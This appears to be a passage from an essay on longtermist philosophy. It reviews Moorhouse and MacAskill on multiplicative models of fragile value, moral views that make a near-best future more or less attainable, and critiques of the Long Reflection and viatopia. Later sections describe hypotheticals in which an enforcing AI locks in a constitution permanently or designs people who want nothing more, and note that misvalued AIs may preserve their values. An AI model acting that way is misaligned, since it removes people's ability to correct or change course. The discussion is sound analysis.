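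Artificial minds raise a similar problem. If people own them as they own software today, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If people give them full voting rights, the minds could soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values are worth preserving for their own sake. People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Machines in permanent bliss, without knowledge or friends, might have almost no value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a civilization of scholars and friends would waste resources that could have produced far more bliss.

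Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take sides in these disputes. They argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable view would accept. They point out that most past societies tolerated slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, often without noticing. Those wrongs came from people's moral beliefs and not from a lack of resources, so abundance alone might not prevent new ones. This is good evidence that a society can be badly wrong without knowing it. It is weaker evidence that a common-sense utopia would be badly wrong, since such a utopia has none of the cruelty in the historical cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill still need a reason to think that one remaining flaw could destroy most of the utopia's value.

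### Multiplying instead of adding

The reason they offer is that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and not their sum. Suppose there are five:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each is 1/2 on average, so the average value of V is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3% of the maximum. If L is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, the chance that V is more than half the maximum is

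1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24) ≈ 0.00075

or about 1 in 1,300. A future that scores 0.8 on every factor is worth only 0.33, and one with four perfect scores and a single 0.1 is worth only 0.1.

These figures are relative to a perfect future. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a less strict standard, a future better than 99.99% of the others. In this model, such a future has a value of about 0.64, and the chance of getting at least half of that is about 1 in 160. Mostly great futures are still rare by this standard, but much less rare than by the stricter one.

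The results also depend heavily on the assumptions, as some variations show.

| Assumption | Average value | Chance of more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| Two independent factors | 0.25 | 15% |
| Five factors that always have the same score | 0.17 | 13% |
| Five independent factors, each between 0.8 and 1 | 0.59 | about 86% |
| The average of five independent factors, instead of their product | 0.5 | 50% |

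The third row could describe a society whose general wisdom, or lack of it, affects how well it handles every issue. The fourth could describe one where wealth and education reliably prevent the worst mistakes. Common-sense utopia looks more like the fourth row than the first, at least for happiness and freedom. The last row assumes that one good can make up for another, which the product model rules out by assumption, as √(ab) did in the earlier budget example. The model clearly illustrates how fragility could work, but it isn't independent evidence that value is fragile.

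It also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. No factor can be negative, so a galaxy of torture scores at least 0. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, because the product of two negative factors is positive. This omission is serious when choosing between targets, since one attraction of a modest target is that it might make such futures less likely.

### Demanding and easygoing moral views

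Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views would make a near-best future a large target. They start with unbounded views, which set no limit on how good a world can be. On the version they consider most plausible, value grows in proportion to resources. They estimate that humanity's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth of the best feasible future.

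Society would also have to put nearly all of those resources to something close to their best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than ordinary ones, because the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of intensity are weak evidence about what future minds could experience, but the general idea is plausible.

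A bounded view, which sets an upper limit on value, may be little more forgiving than an unbounded one if the limit applies to the whole universe, including any distant alien civilizations. Humanity's contribution is then probably a tiny part of the total, and even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the two views treat human resources in much the same way.

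If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, common-sense utopia could come close to it. Whether it does depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) be the value of x units of good, and suppose x units of bad take away the same amount. One future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and no bad. A view that applies the limit to good and bad separately values them at

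f(10) − f(1) = 0.37 and f(5) = 0.99

A view that first subtracts the bad from the good values them at

f(10 − 1) = 0.9999 and f(5) = 0.99

On the first view, a single unit of bad removes most of the future's value, because extra goods add almost nothing near the limit. If one common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to the limit, then one star system's worth of misery can prevent a mostly great future, even if every other reachable star has a flourishing society.

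The second view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. If a future contains a million galaxies of good and a million of bad, they cancel out, so adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small and rather implausible group. But demanding views have odd consequences too. On the unbounded view above, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Somebody could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt the view rather than the value of the utopia.

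How much builders should sacrifice for a better future depends heavily on the choice of moral view. To illustrate, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. If hitting an ambitious target is worth 1 and failure is worth nothing, then at 0.8 a modest target is the better bet if it is more than 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the ambitious one, while at 0.0001 it has to be more than 10,000 times as likely.

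Someone unsure which of the three views is right could weight them equally, which gives an average of about 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods give the unbounded view more influence. They compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious plan that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious plan comes out far worse than extinction under one method of comparison and much better than the cautious plan under another. So there is no agreed figure for how much value a modest target would lose.

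They also accept that a future worth less than half of the best could be wonderful in absolute terms. A common-sense utopia that left distant galaxies empty would make no existing person worse off, but one that mistreated billions of artificial minds would harm those minds. On many moral views, builders of a modest utopia therefore have a much stronger reason to worry about hidden mistreatment than about unused galaxies.

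### A modest utopia as a stage

Settling for less would sacrifice much less value if it were temporary. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. He calls the middle phase the Long Reflection. As *What is existential security* explains, even a low yearly risk adds up over such a long period, so the risk has to keep falling or already be tiny.

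In an interview that Felix Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before settling other stars. The delay would be only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years that civilization might last. The purpose is similar to CEV's, but people would do the reflecting themselves instead of having an AI estimate what they would conclude.

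MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea, of which the Long Reflection is one possible version. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a society still in transition but heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what career to choose, since a good education is useful in many careers.

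Utopians try to describe the ideal society and build it, and MacAskill thinks the history of utopias shows how often this goes wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred piecemeal repair, which means dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time, with no overall destination. MacAskill likes much of this approach but doubts that it could guide people through a transition to superintelligence. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser, and they couldn't tell from a list of urgent problems which matters more. With viatopia as the goal, they could judge a policy by whether it leaves society better able to find and reach an excellent future.

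The stage has to preserve things that are useful for almost any destination. MacAskill's provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low risks of catastrophe. The stage also has to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win and give people decision procedures that serve what they value. It has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

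Most of the first group describes a modest utopia, but such a utopia could lack everything in the second group. A happy society where nobody questions anything isn't a viatopia by MacAskill's definition, unless it happens to be heading for an excellent future anyway. Some items on the list are also in tension, because structures strong enough to resist being overturned may also resist improvement.

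Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives a reason why such a stage might be easier to aim for than a finished set of values. A slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while an AI or a society with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. The essay also argues that AI companies probably won't build AIs that are morally uncertain and try to find out what is good, because companies want predictable, uncontroversial products and fear losing control.

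### Whether the stage could begin or end

Stocker argues that people couldn't reach the Long Reflection without first making some of the decisions it is meant to postpone. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, they might need a world government or a single dominant power. Getting people to wait might require extending their lives, since otherwise some 500 generations would have to forgo benefits for descendants they would never meet. The philosophers might also defend whatever society had made their work possible, as Aristotle defended slavery.

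He adds that somebody would be tempted to break the agreement. If the first group to settle the galaxy can keep it, each group has a reason to leave before the others do. Stopping them could require an authoritarian government, and setting one up would be another decision made before the reflection started. Stocker considers whether powerful computers could finish the reflection in days. That would remove much of the temptation, but people would still have to build the computers without making an irreversible mistake.

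The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that irreversible change can come from many small choices as well as from a few dramatic events. Within decades, those choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes would require a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war alone. People might also come to regard their static world as ideal, and if leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep everyone there forever.

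In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's essay, one participant says that even a permanent reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity. Hanson answers that he would prefer unrestrained competition among software copies of human brains to an eternal reflection, because he sees a great deal of value in a world with such competition. Their dispute is partly about values, so it doesn't settle whether the reflection would last forever.

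*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that people would reason worse if nothing depended on the results. Business and engineering reward people who understand the world. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and moral arguments might become a way of claiming a larger share. The essay admits that the Long Reflection might not forbid growth. But its preferred solution is to reflect while economies grow and people settle other galaxies, which gives up much of the point of waiting.

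These objections are strongest against a literal 10,000-year pause. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord didn't mean his proposal to be so exact. A society could continue to grow, trade and experiment while postponing a short list of decisions, such as who owns other star systems. This would answer much of Hanson's complaint about intrusive government, though not Stocker's point about the temptation to leave first.

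### How a temporary arrangement becomes permanent

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes its definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at some moment if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, but could predict it much better afterward. A feature can be locked in even if people could still change it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

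Suppose a dominant power wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AI to enforce the constitution, gives it control over the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. From time to time it runs the original copy to check that later versions haven't drifted. Builders might protect a modest utopia from rivals in roughly the same way. Even if they meant the utopia to be a temporary stage, a guardian AI could make it permanent by doing its job well.

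Other technologies would remove the usual sources of change. Leaders who don't age could stay in power indefinitely. People could make some of their beliefs unshakeable, and they could choose the preferences of their children and of new artificial minds. Choosing preferences is an especially awkward problem for a modest utopia, because an AI aiming for a contented population could design people who want nothing more, and they would sincerely vote to keep everything as it is.

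Outside pressure could also disappear. A society that has already made every important invention won't face disruption from new ones, and a world government has no competitors. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them permanently. The essay estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output might be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the first round of claims could end quickly.

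A regime doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. It might use ten secure years to make the next twenty secure, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime lasts depends on how fast it becomes safer. If it has a 10% chance of collapsing in each period, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly collapse eventually. If the chance of collapse instead halves each period, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

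### Deadlines and short renewals

One proposed safeguard is to make new institutions expire unless people renew them. *How to Make the Future Better* cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's founders adopted interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent ones began five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Intelsat is a useful precedent for starting a temporary arrangement, but its members could leave or renegotiate, and no AI army was enforcing the old terms.

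MacAskill also recommends delaying claims on space, for example with a treaty clause that requires international agreement for ownership beyond the solar system. To prevent autocracy, he suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups. These measures would make it harder for one group to prolong the stage for its own benefit. He presents most of his proposals as ideas that need more research.

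Hanson worried about a rule that requires a strong consensus to end the stage, because a small group could then prolong it forever. An expiry date reverses this rule by requiring a strong consensus to continue, which lets a small group end the stage early and race to colonize space. It might make sense to let ordinary laws lapse easily but make the ban on claiming other galaxies harder to end, though that ban would then be the part most likely to become permanent.

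MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with short, renewable arrangements, so that no one has to agree to a thousand years of philosophy at the start. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. Or delegates from every country could spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, then meet again. Each renewal would draw on better information and advice.

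A commenter on the proposal warned that people who want faster progress would see a one-month pause as the first step towards an endless one. Another pointed out that a series of constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer also describes gradual lock-in. That seems right, and the length of each term can't show whether the arrangement is temporary or is gradually becoming permanent. It matters more whether the delegates still have a workable alternative when the term ends, and whether the AI that enforces the old constitution would let them choose it.
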